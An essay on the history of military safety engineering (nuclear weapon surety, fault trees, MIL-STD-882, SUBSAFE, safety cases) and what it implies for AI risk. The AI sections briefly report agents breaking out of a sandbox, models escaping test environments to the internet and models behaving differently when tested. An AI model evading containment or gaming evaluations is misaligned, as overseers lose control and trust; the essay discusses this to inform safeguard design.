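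All these limits apply to malfunctioning components, not to a person who deliberately sends the right signals. Walske told the civilian weapon builders that he expected the new standards to add nothing to the time or cost of developing a weapon, which proved far too optimistic.

### Why the accident record could not prove safety

An obvious way to check a weapon against the limit is to count accidents. In *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapon accidents, Eric Schlosser reports that by the late 1960s 23 weapons had been directly exposed to fire and none had detonated. Suppose that each fire carries the same unknown chance p of a nuclear explosion. The chance of 23 fires in a row without one is

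(1 − p)²³

The usual 95 per cent confidence bound is the largest p that would still produce such a clean run at least 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.12. The record therefore rules out only a chance above about 12 per cent per fire, while the limit was one in a million.

The same equation gives the number of failure-free trials needed to support a given claim. For p = 10⁻⁶, solving (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3 million. For long runs without a failure, the upper bound on p is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

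| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per trial |
|---|---|
| 23 | 12% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

No one will run a test that burns three million warheads. The 12 per cent bound is too optimistic, because it treats the 23 exposures as independent. Bombs on the same aircraft burn in the same fire, as four did at Thule, so if one avoids a nuclear detonation, the others probably will too. If the 23 weapons had been in only eight separate fires (a hypothetical figure), the bound would rise to about 31 per cent.

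A count of explosions also leaves out near misses. Three of four safeguards failed at Goldsboro, but the count includes it as one more accident without a detonation, which looks reassuring. Engineers learn more from the state of the bomb than from knowing that it did not explode, but for years the military withheld many accident reports from the weapons' designers.

### Sandia's design principles

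In July 1968 Sandia set up a nuclear safety department under Stevens. As he remembers it, he told his superiors that if a small staff could not find a way to make weapons safer by orders of magnitude, the laboratory could disband it. His first rule was that the new approach must not depend on arguments about probability, because he had seen contractors claim that the chance of an accident was less than one in ten billion when no data could support such a number.

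His staff tried the calculation themselves to see how hard it was. They drew a circuit with switches like those in early nuclear weapons and labelled it an electric stove so that an outside contractor could work on it without secrecy rules. They then had Sandia's fastest scientific computer list the ways the circuit could go wrong, but there were far too many to examine.

A team under Stan Spray then burned, crushed and overloaded components to see what happened. Designers had assumed that solder joints would open in a fire, or that a short circuit to ground would leave the bomb a dud. Instead, the plastic around circuit boards charred and began to conduct electricity, so current could pass between circuits that were designed to be separate. One of the failed boards came from the W72, a weapon that had just entered production. Sandia's managers urged the government to stop production and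 recall the five or so already built, and engineers added fuses to all of them.

Wolfgang calls Spray's team the Independent Safety Assessment Group, but by Stevens's account the new department's independence was limited. It was separate from the engineers who developed each weapon, so it had no design of its own to defend. However, Stevens never asked it to certify anyone's work, and each weapon's project engineers and their managers remained responsible for safety. The department developed safety ideas and pressed the project engineers to adopt them. Stevens wanted the designers to put their hardware on a table and state how it would behave, and he wanted sceptics to try to prove them wrong.

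By the early 1970s this work had produced three design principles, which Sandia calls Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

**Isolation** keeps stray energy away from the parts that a nuclear detonation requires. Designers put those parts in an "exclusion region" enclosed by a sealed metal barrier. Arming signals enter through switches called strong links, which are built to keep blocking stray energy in an accident.

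**Incompatibility** means that nothing in an accident should resemble the signal that opens a strong link. The link needs a long, specific pattern instead of a simple 28-volt supply. The weapon does not store this pattern and receives it only when the crew arms the weapon. A strong link that receives a wrong pattern locks permanently.

**Inoperability** deals with accidents that no barrier can survive. Designers put a weak link inside the exclusion region. This is a part that the weapon needs to detonate, and it fails early and permanently. In the example on Donnell's slides, the weak link is a capacitor that fails at 300°F (about 150°C), while the strong link holds until 1,100°F (about 590°C). In a fire, the weapon would therefore become unable to detonate before the strong link failed.

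This meant the engineers only had to show that one part would always fail before another, which they could do from the melting points and other physical properties of the materials. They no longer had to predict everything a bomb might do in any possible fire.

### Whether the principles justify the number

The government still wanted one in a million, so Sandia's engineers connected the principles to the limit by multiplication. A single device that fails only once in a million accidents is almost impossible to verify. Wolfgang notes that testing one would use up far more parts than the weapons programme would ever build. Designers instead use two separate safety subsystems, each with a chance of failure of no more than one in a thousand:

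10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

A third subsystem covers normal environments and brings the figure to one in a billion.

The multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. Suppose that in one of every hundred accidents that defeat the first strong link, the same blow or fire also defeats the second. The combined chance is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the limit. Designers can reduce this danger by making the two links differently, but it is hard to prove that they share no weakness. It is also hard to show that a single link fails in only one of a thousand accidents. By the table above, that takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and Donnell concedes that no number of destructive tests would be enough because accident conditions are so uncertain.

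The weak link makes the case considerably stronger. A fire is the most obvious thing that could defeat both strong links at once, and with a weak link the argument for safety in a fire no longer depends on multiplying failure probabilities. It resembles Konopinski and his colleagues' calculation for nitrogen, in which one quantity exceeds another across the whole range. The argument still depends on the weapon's layout, since a fire on one side could heat the strong link first.

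Weaver claims that a properly built weapon of this kind meets Walske's limits in any type of accident. Stevens wrote, in a passage the National Security Archive quotes, that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". His caution is better founded, because the figure of one in a million is a design target that nobody has measured. The principles are still good evidence that a modern warhead is much safer than the bombs that fell at Goldsboro, since engineers can name the physical reason it would stay safe.

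### Why older weapons stayed on alert until 1990

Sandia had its new design method by 1972, but the method applied mostly to weapons not yet built. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of the laboratory, wrote to the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon had safety problems and needed new parts or retirement. His staff took a board of burned and crushed components to Washington to illustrate their briefing. Stevens recalled that defence officials were angry because they saw the briefing as an attack on their management of the stockpile, and that the usual response was delay. Some of Sandia's managers had also opposed a retrofit. They thought it would suggest that the laboratory had made mistakes, and would take money from new weapons that were going to replace the old ones anyway.

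The armed forces had serious reasons for caution, because they were responsible for the "always" half of the requirement and deterrence depended on it. In the late 1950s, when Sandia proposed sensors to keep missile warheads from arming before launch, the Army answered that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. Such worries proved justified in the 1960s, when the Livermore weapons laboratory fitted a safety mechanism to the W47, a warhead for submarine missiles. The mechanism worked so badly that the Navy had almost no confidence that the warhead would explode. According to Schlosser, Livermore spent four years trying to repair it before the Navy had to replace every one. Sandia added to the resistance by calling its sensors "goofproofers", which Air Force officers took as an insult to their crews.

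A well-made strong link reduces reliability only slightly. If it fails to open once in a thousand attempts, a force of 1,000 weapons loses one. The W47 shows that designers could not always guarantee a well-made link, so the military was right to demand thorough trials before it altered thousands of working weapons. But the need for trials does not explain why it kept the unaltered weapons on alert bombers, close to fuel and engines, in the meantime. It had ended airborne alert in a single day, and it could have moved these weapons into storage at little expense. Fewer bombers would then have been ready to leave during a surprise attack, and in the middle of the Cold War commanders judged that the greater risk. They could also point out that no weapon had ever gone off by accident, which is again the argument from a clean record.

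As late as 1990, only half the stockpile had the new safety design. The dispute centred on the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile that B-52s carried on alert. Sixteen years of briefings had not ended this practice, but outside pressure did. Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress, and the Washington Post published the story. By the end of 1990, the secretary of defense, Richard Cheney, had permanently banned crews from loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

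### Permissive action links

Strong links protect against accidents, but preventing unauthorised use requires a different device, the permissive action link, which is a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In the early 1960s the United States had nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, and officials feared that an ally, a thief or a rogue officer might use one. A Sandia report of October 1961 recommended coded controls and a rule that nobody should ever be alone with a weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted locks, arguing that no one device could improve both safety and readiness, and some early models did malfunction when their batteries ran down.

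The United States later shared this technology with the Soviet Union, since a Soviet weapon in the wrong hands would endanger Americans too. People who want the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety cite this case. Ding found that such sharing takes more trust when the technology is more complex. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons. The first is that cooperation is easier when specialists already know each other, as American and Soviet specialists did. The lack of such contacts held back cooperation with China and Pakistan. The second is that a safety device can change how its owner behaves. US officials decided against helping Pakistan partly because they feared that better locks would encourage it to keep its weapons closer to launch.

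The second problem is worse for AI. A permissive action link might make a country readier to use its bomb, but it does not make the bomb more powerful. RAND gives examples of AI safety methods that do add to a model's abilities. Training a model on human ratings of its answers can make it more obedient to any set of values, including a censor's. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also serve as training material for them. RAND therefore suggests that the two countries start with subjects that reveal less, such as how to report incidents. China has practical experience with reporting because all three of its AI regulations require some form of it.

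A company that keeps a model's weights on its own machines can require two people to approve a release, or a code before an agent takes an irreversible step. These locks don't work on weights that the company has published, since users can run their own copies without them. Designers of permissive action links didn't have this problem, because they could assume that a thief would have to get past a mechanism buried inside the weapon.

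### Whether AI can have surety

Gibbons concludes in War on the Rocks that surety looks much easier for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI. She contrasts warheads in military custody with models that companies profit from spreading. She regards AI companies' precautions so far, such as delaying a release, as modest.

Her conclusion is right, and the history of warhead safety gives a stronger reason for it than the business model does. Even if a government made a company keep its models under guard, which it could in principle do, someone would still have to build a safe container. Sandia's engineers solved that problem for warheads by relying on physical facts that do not change. A capacitor that fails at 150°C will fail at that temperature in any fire. AI developers know of no comparable property of a model that would reliably disable it before it got out of its container. They can build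 a similar safeguard around the model, such as servers that cut an agent's access as soon as monitoring stops. Like a weak link, this safeguard fails safe, but it works only while the model stays on those servers.

A strong link's pattern is safe from accidents because stray current is very unlikely to produce it by chance. But an AI agent, unlike a fire, can look for weaknesses. If it needs a password to finish its task, it may search for one. In the July incident, the agents found a flaw in their sandbox because they were trying to get past it. This also means that the barriers' failure rates can't simply be multiplied. If two barriers each stop 999 agents in 1,000, more than one in a million will get through both, because an agent clever enough to get through the first is more likely than most to get through the second.

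Isolation (the first of Sandia's principles) and fail-safe design still make sense for a laboratory testing an AI model. The one-in-a-million figure does not apply to AI, nor does the assurance that the design will hold in accidents nobody has imagined.

### What a clean evaluation record can show

AI developers have one large advantage over weapon engineers, which is that they can repeat a test without destroying anything. Three million trials were not feasible for a warhead, but they are for a short, automated test of a model. If a model refuses a certain kind of dangerous request 3,000 times out of 3,000, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that it would comply with fewer than one in 1,000 such requests. That bound is useful, but the number of failures depends on usage as much as on the rate. If people make a million such requests a day, a rate just under the bound would mean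 almost 1,000 failures a day.

The calculation holds only if the test requests are a fair sample of what the model will meet in use. Several things can spoil the sample:

- The requests may be variations on a few themes, so that 3,000 trials amount to far fewer, like bombs in the same fire.
- Attackers do not choose requests at random. They look for the ones that work.
- A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently.
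- A new version of the model, or new tools for it to use, may make the old record irrelevant.

More trials do not reduce any of these problems. A clean record is therefore poor evidence about a rare disaster that depends on unfamiliar conditions, even though it is good evidence about common failures under familiar ones. A single failure is more informative because it proves that the failure is possible.

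AI developers can no longer point to a clean record on containment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that advanced models got out of test environments and reached the internet without permission, according to Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, a Bulgarian report on an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. The sensible response is to do what Sandia did after 1968 and have people outside the project break the safeguards on purpose to find out which had only seemed to work. Developers would also need to record how many barriers held in each test, because a laboratory that logs only escapes would count a test as a success even if the agent got past three of four barriers.

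## Ballistic missiles and the origin of system safety

The missiles that carried nuclear warheads had dangers of their own. The first American long-range missiles, Atlas and Titan I, burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, and crews practised loading both propellants in underground silos. On 3 December 1960, at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, a crew filled a Titan I, raised it to the surface on the silo's elevator and began to lower it again. The elevator failed, and the missile fell and exploded, destroying the silo but killing nobody. According to a later Air Force safety handbook, the designers had planned for the elevator to lift a full missile for launch but had not considered that it would also have to lower one after a rehearsal.

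Testing the elevator's parts individually would not have exposed this mistake, because each part could meet its specification. The fault was in how the elevator, the missile and the crew's procedure interacted, and no single team of engineers was responsible for that interaction.

Aircraft makers had long relied on a method called "fly-fix-fly", in which they flew a design, investigated the crashes and corrected whatever had broken. This was tolerable when a crash destroyed one aircraft, and the Air Force could often blame the pilot. Missiles had no pilot to blame, and an accident could destroy the whole launch site. Between June 1963 and May 1964, four Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos during fuelling exercises, three in New Mexico and one in Oklahoma.

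In 1962 the Air Force's missile division issued requirements for a different method, "system safety", which meant looking for hazards across the whole weapon before anyone built it and continuing until its retirement. Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile, was the first whose contracts required a formal system safety programme. In 1969 the Pentagon turned the requirements into MIL-STD-882, a standard for all the armed forces.

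Engineers had designed the Titan II before these rules took hold, and it stayed in service until 1987. On the evening of 18 September 1980, at a silo near Damascus, Arkansas, a technician dropped a heavy socket from his wrench. It fell more than 20 metres, bounced and pierced one of the missile's fuel tanks. The Titan II's fuel and oxidiser ignite on contact. Fuel leaked for more than eight hours while officers disagreed about what to do, and early the next morning the missile exploded. The blast killed an airman, David Livingston, and injured 21 others. It also threw the 9-megaton warhead, which did not detonate, out of the silo.

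Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* that the technician had used a different wrench from the one his instructions required. Because people who work with tools will sometimes drop them, a system safety engineer would ask why a dropped tool could destroy the missile, rather than stop at blaming the technician.

### Fault trees

In the early 1960s the Air Force wanted to know whether the Minuteman missile's launch control system could send a launch signal by accident, and H. A. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised a systematic way to find out. He started with the accidental signal and worked backwards to everything that could cause it, drawing the causes as a branching diagram called a fault tree. Boeing, a main contractor for Minuteman, then applied the method to the rest of the missile.

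Two kinds of junction do most of the work. An AND gate means that the event above it happens only if all the events below it happen. An OR gate means that any one of them is enough. A small tree for a silo like the one at Damascus could look like this, with invented probabilities for one missile in one year:

- Fuel and oxidiser meet in the silo (AND)
  - Fuel escapes (OR)
    - A technician punctures the fuel tank: 0.001
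    - A valve or seal leaks: 0.004
  - Oxidiser escapes: 0.002

For the OR gate, the analyst works out the chance that neither leak happens and subtracts it from 1:

1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.004) = 0.004996, or about 0.005

When the probabilities are this small, adding them gives almost the same answer. For the AND gate, the analyst multiplies:

0.005 × 0.002 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

The United States kept 54 Titan IIs on duty, so at this rate the force would suffer such an accident about once in 1,850 years. The estimate is conservative, because two leaks in the same year need not happen at the same time.

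But as with the two strong links in a warhead, the multiplication holds only if the failures are independent, and in the Titan II they were not. The damaged fuel tank sat below an oxidiser tank. As the fuel drained away at Damascus, engineers feared that the emptying tank would buckle under the weight above it and tear the oxidiser tank open. A single dropped socket could therefore cause both leaks. Engineers call this a common cause. If one fuel leak in five ended that way, the figure would be

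0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

This is a hundred times higher, and the force would now expect an accident about every 19 years. Better valves on the oxidiser tank would barely change the result. To lower it, engineers would have to stop tools from falling on the fuel tank or stop the tank from collapsing when it emptied.

Drawing a fault tree is useful even if nobody trusts the numbers, because engineers have to ask which branches share a cause. It cannot help with causes they leave out. For example, even if the designers of the Titan I elevator had drawn an excellent tree for lifting the missile, they could still have lost the silo.

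### The current military standard

MIL-STD-882, which does not require a precise probability for every hazard, sorts accidents into four classes of severity. A catastrophic accident can kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do major and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical accident can cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. An accident is marginal if someone misses at least a day of work and negligible if no one does.

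The standard then grades how likely the accident is over the life of the equipment and combines the two grades in a matrix:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

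A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that engineers have removed. An appendix suggests probability ranges for the other levels. "Remote", for instance, covers probabilities between one in a million and one in a thousand, and "improbable" covers anything lower.

Engineers must first try to remove a hazard by design. If they cannot, they try to reduce it, then add protective devices, then warnings. Procedures and training come last, since they depend on people following them. The rule at Damascus about which wrench to use was a procedure, the weakest kind of safeguard.

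Someone must then accept the remaining risk. Under Pentagon policy, a programme manager can accept a medium or low risk, a serious one goes to the executive in charge of a group of programmes, and a high one goes to the head of acquisition for the whole service. Representatives of the weapon's users must also agree to serious and high risks. Commands can add their own rules. At one test complex, the Air Force merges medium and low risks into a single class. A squadron commander or director must approve risks in this class, and staff must review them every three years.

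The standard sets no absolute limit on risk. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the current edition of MIL-STD-882, defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate official is willing to accept without further mitigation. The risk matrix therefore mainly determines which official must accept a risk. It also has no severity category above catastrophic, so an accident that kills one mechanic falls in the same category as one that destroys a city. This is workable for a truck or a radar, but the United States needed the much stricter Walske criteria for nuclear detonation.

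The standard uses a separate method for software because the probability that a software function will fail is hard to determine and cannot be derived from historical data. This method assesses how much control the software has.

| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, leaving no chance for anything else to intervene |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene |
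| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Gives commands that something or someone else must complete |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator information for a decision |
| 5. No safety impact | Does nothing that affects safety |

The software's category and the severity of the accident it could cause determine how thoroughly the developer must check it. If autonomous software could cause a catastrophe, the developer has to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If the developer skips any of this, the programme must either pay for the missing work or treat the software as a high risk and ask the most senior official to accept that risk.

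This scheme suits AI better than the matrix because it doesn't require a failure rate. It also grades each use of a model rather than the model itself. A language model that summarises maintenance records for an engineer would count as influential, while the same model with authority to open fuel valves would be semi-autonomous or autonomous. The scheme fails for a model that anyone can download, because the company that published it cannot know how much control users will give the model.

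The latest version listed in a standards catalogue is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), the 2012 edition with a first set of changes dated 27 September 2023. Those changes came from a Pentagon plan to reduce harm to civilians. According to *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a presentation by two Pentagon officials, a military working group has since found 62 gaps in the text. At the time of the presentation, the group had not yet decided whether to recommend a new edition and was also considering replacing the standard with civilian ones.

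### How safe is safe enough?

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and then on civil reactors, wanted to know how much risk a society accepts. His 1969 paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* proposed estimating this from accident statistics. He reasoned that societies had reached an acceptable balance of benefits and deaths by trial, error and correction, so existing death rates would show what people accept. He found that people tolerate roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them.

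Starr judged nuclear power stations against his count of about four deaths a year for each large conventional one, and this yardstick drew objections at once. A newspaper column of the time, *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate In Terms of Electrocution*, replied that such studies rest on shaky data and contrived models, and that people pursue them for lack of anything better. A more serious problem is that a death rate records what people have put up with, which may be more than they would agree to if asked. Respondents to a survey that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues published in 1978 thought the risks of most activities were too high.

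Starr later proposed actual limits for nuclear power. Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, set an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, about the level of the everyday risks that people normally accept. Designers would aim for a much lower target, 10⁻⁸. Among a million people exposed at the upper bound, 100 would die each year. At the target, one would die each century:

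10⁻⁸ × 1,000,000 = 0.01 deaths per year

Starr's abstract gives the death rate here as 0.1 per million, which is ten times too high for a probability of 10⁻⁸. He described the target as about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. If that natural risk is about one in a million per year, as analysts often assume, the probability is right and the death rate is wrong.

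The target is ten thousand times stricter than the bound. Starr left this gap on purpose because he knew that probability estimates for reactors were uncertain. If a plant designed for 10⁻⁸ turned out to be a thousand times more dangerous than its designers calculated, it would still be within the bound.

In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose a limit between Starr's two. Under its policy, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that people living within a mile already face. For Americans at the time, that was an added risk of roughly 1 in 2 million per year. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an official history by the Commission, describes how the agency chose the limit. Before adopting the policy, the agency held two workshops with industry, public interest groups and universities, and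 asked the public to comment on a draft.

### The charge that AI developers have lowered the bar

AI developers have not adopted limits of this kind. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that developers have replaced such limits with weaker standards of their own, and call this "safety revisionism". Both work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the technology industry, and they are mainly concerned with armed forces that buy general-purpose AI models.

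Khlaaf and West object partly to who decides which risks are acceptable. They read Starr as saying that, in a democracy, engineers estimate a risk and elected institutions decide whether to accept it. AI companies now do both. Khlaaf and West think talk of an arms race with China makes this worse, because any delay then seems like the greater danger.

Khlaaf and West also object to what the companies measure. Traditional requirements are specific. For example, the highest grade on one scale they reproduce allows a safety function to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. By contrast, they cite companies' promises that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", a phrase the companies neither define nor quantify. Developers support such promises with tests of a model's general abilities, which reveal little about how it will perform in a particular use. Khlaaf and West compare this with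 aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, not a generic vehicle. A model that does well on puzzles may still mistranslate an intercepted phone call in Arabic, and a targeting system could then act on the error.

They are right about military purchases. The buyer knows what the system is for and can analyse its hazards, and MIL-STD-882 already sets out how to do so. Having a general benchmark does not justify skipping that analysis.

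Their history is less convincing. They present the Cold War as a time when broad democratic deliberation produced the accepted limits. That fairly describes the reactor policy, but it came late. Until a major study of reactor accidents in 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no method for calculating a plant's overall risk. It and its predecessor had licensed reactors on the basis of engineering judgement and cautious assumptions about the worst accidents. In weapons programmes, officials set the limits with little or no public debate, as Walske did. Starr's 1981 proposal also fits their argument poorly, because it relied heavily on the owners' financial interest in protecting their plants, with the regulator supplementing and checking that interest.

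So the demand that outsiders set the limits for AI has to be justified mostly on its own merits. The argument for it is quite strong, because the people a model might harm have no vote in the company that releases it.

### Capability thresholds and the missing probabilities

Companies that use capability thresholds can reply that a risk threshold is useless if nobody can tell whether a model meets it. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung made this argument in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They regard risk thresholds as more principled but capability thresholds as easier to evaluate. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use that to choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions about a model mainly on those capability thresholds.

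Nuclear history partly supports them. Reactor analysts could build their trees from records of how often pumps and valves fail, but AI developers have no such records for the worst harms. Many of those harms also depend on someone who intends them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring that risk. MIL-STD-882 likewise does not use failure probabilities for software.

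Khlaaf and West would say that misuse is a separate problem from safety as engineers define it. Separating them keeps the definition of safety clear, but a government deciding whether to allow the release of a model that can help make a pathogen still has to consider misuse, and testing what the model can do is an obvious place to start.

Still, the lack of probabilities does not excuse a company from the first of the three steps. Every capability threshold contains a judgement about acceptable risk. A company that adds safeguards once a model can help a biology student is accepting less risk than one that waits until the model can help a complete novice. If neither says how much harm it will tolerate, outsiders cannot tell whether either threshold is sensible, or whether the company has moved it to suit a product.

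Some researchers are trying to supply the missing estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, borrows from the methods used for reactors. Assessors go through a system's abilities and the settings in which people use it, trace the steps from each one to a possible harm, and then estimate how severe and how likely the harm is. They write down their assumptions as they go. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has built similar models for cyberattacks that use AI. In simplified form, they multiply four quantities:

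expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Experts use a model's scores on hacking tests to estimate how much its help would raise each of four quantities. The result is the product of the four, so if each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81.

The 1975 reactor study had the same problem. Three years later, an expert review found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. Regulators kept the method but treated its numbers with more caution, and AI developers could do the same. An estimate with a wide range could still show that one safeguard matters far more than another, as the Titan II tree does with invented numbers. The estimate would not be precise enough to show that a model meets a limit of one in a million.

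### What the EU code asks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, falls between the two sides. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety covers the most capable models and lists four dangers that developers must always assess: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

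Under the code, the developer must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each danger. It may use words, scores or a matrix instead of exact numbers. It must also define tiers of risk in advance and explain why a model in a given tier would be acceptable. The tiers must be based on what a model can do, but the developer may add other measures, including estimates of risk. It must leave a safety margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not go ahead with the model until it has reduced that risk.

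The code does not set a level of acceptable risk. Each company proposes its own and defends it to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge the reasoning. This is more than most companies had to do before, and it gives outsiders a written standard to challenge. But under MIL-STD-882, a manager who wants to proceed with a high-risk weapon has to persuade a more senior official and the people who will use it. Under the code, an AI company can accept the risk on behalf of everyone else without asking them.

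## Proving a system safe, from US submarines to the Nimrod aircraft

An official who accepts the risk of a weapon, like the head of an AI company who approves a model, relies on other people's evidence that the risk is as low as they claim. Armed forces have two well-known ways of producing such evidence before a system enters use. The US Navy certifies its submarines through its SUBSAFE programme, which covers a few dangers and requires a written record of every check. British forces use the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

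People who propose safety cases for AI usually point out that defence and other dangerous industries have used them for decades. That history includes the deaths of 14 people when RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire about eighteen months after the aircraft's safety case was completed.

### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern coast of the United States. All 129 people on board died, 17 of them civilians. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks, but moisture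 in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

The Navy had had a warning. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on condition that the testing did not delay the ship. About 14 per cent, or 20 joints, were substandard. Applied to all the joints, that rate gives

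0.14 × 3,000 = 420 substandard joints

If the 145 joints were a fair sample, the true number of unsound joints was probably between roughly 250 and 600, allowing for sampling error. Thresher went to sea anyway, because nobody had to show that the other 2,855 joints were sound before it dived.

### What SUBSAFE requires

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking. The programme's only purpose is to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE also does not cover the submarine's ability to carry out its mission. Navy engineers draw a boundary around the structures and equipment that matter for flooding and recovery, and SUBSAFE's rules apply only inside it.

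Every piece of work inside the boundary must have "objective quality evidence", meaning records such as weld forms, pressure test results and the signature of the worker who certifies the job. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify work without such evidence, however skilled the worker or good the result. Under this rule, a shipyard that had tested 145 joints and found 20 bad ones would have to produce evidence for the joints it had not tested.

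Three offices at the Navy's ship engineering command share the responsibility:

- The programme manager runs construction or repair and answers for cost and schedule.
- The technical authority sets the standards, and only it can approve a departure from them.
- The safety office manages SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work.

When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a certifying official, with the other two offices represented. Any of the three can halt the process until someone resolves the problem. The manager has the most reason to hurry but cannot waive a requirement. The offices are independent of one another but not of the Navy, since all three belong to the same command.

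Auditors check each new or overhauled submarine by examining a sample of its records and installed equipment. They also visit shipyards, engineering offices and the command's own headquarters to see whether each can produce work that deserves certification. After a submarine enters service, anyone who opens a certified system has to sign for the work and the tests that follow. Every year staff hear a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

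None of this prevented a decline in the 1980s. In 1984 the Navy ordered an evaluation of the whole programme, and in September 1985, 22 years after the programme began, it made the safety office an independent organisation. The new office's audits and a review by senior submarine specialists then found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat requirements as goals.

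### What the loss record can prove

Between 1915 and 1963 the United States lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. In the 40 years between SUBSAFE's creation and Sullivan's testimony, it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men on board. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification.

To see whether luck could explain the improvement, suppose that losses happen independently at a steady rate of r per year. The chance of no losses in t years is then

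e^(−rt)

At the old rate of one loss every three years, the chance of 40 years without a loss is about 1 in 600,000. But that rate is an average over half a century in which submarines changed enormously, and it might have fallen after 1963 even without SUBSAFE. The table repeats the calculation with lower rates.

| Assumed loss rate without SUBSAFE | Expected losses in 40 years | Chance of no losses |
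|---|---|---|
| One every 3 years | 13.3 | 1 in 600,000 |
| One every 10 years | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| One every 20 years | 2 | 1 in 7 |

Even these figures are generous to SUBSAFE, because they count the early years, when many submarines had no certificate yet.

Sullivan said the evidence indicated that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss of Scorpion. If he is right, Scorpion should not count against the programme. But the same test then applies to the 16 earlier losses. If some of those submarines sank for reasons that SUBSAFE does not address, the programme cannot be credited with ending losses of that kind.

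The record therefore shows that US submarines became much safer, but not how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE. The better argument for the programme is that it covers the joints and the ballast system that probably failed on Thresher, and requires proof that they work.

### The safety case

SUBSAFE suits a danger that engineers already understand. The Navy knew the danger and could write requirements to prevent it. A safety case, by contrast, requires the people responsible for a system to find the hazards themselves and explain why their precautions are enough. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

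The standard military definition of a safety case comes from UK Defence Standard 00-56, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) repeats it. Under this definition, a safety case is a "structured argument", supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

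Imagine a patrol aircraft with a very hot air pipe running through a bay next to its fuel tanks. Part of its safety case might look like this:

- Claim: a fire in this bay will not destroy the aircraft on a patrol flight.
- Argument: a fire needs fuel and something hot enough to light it. The design keeps fuel away from the pipe. If fuel gets there anyway, an extinguisher will put out the fire before it spreads.
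- Evidence: leak records for the fuel couplings, inspections of the pipe's insulation, and a trial of the extinguisher.

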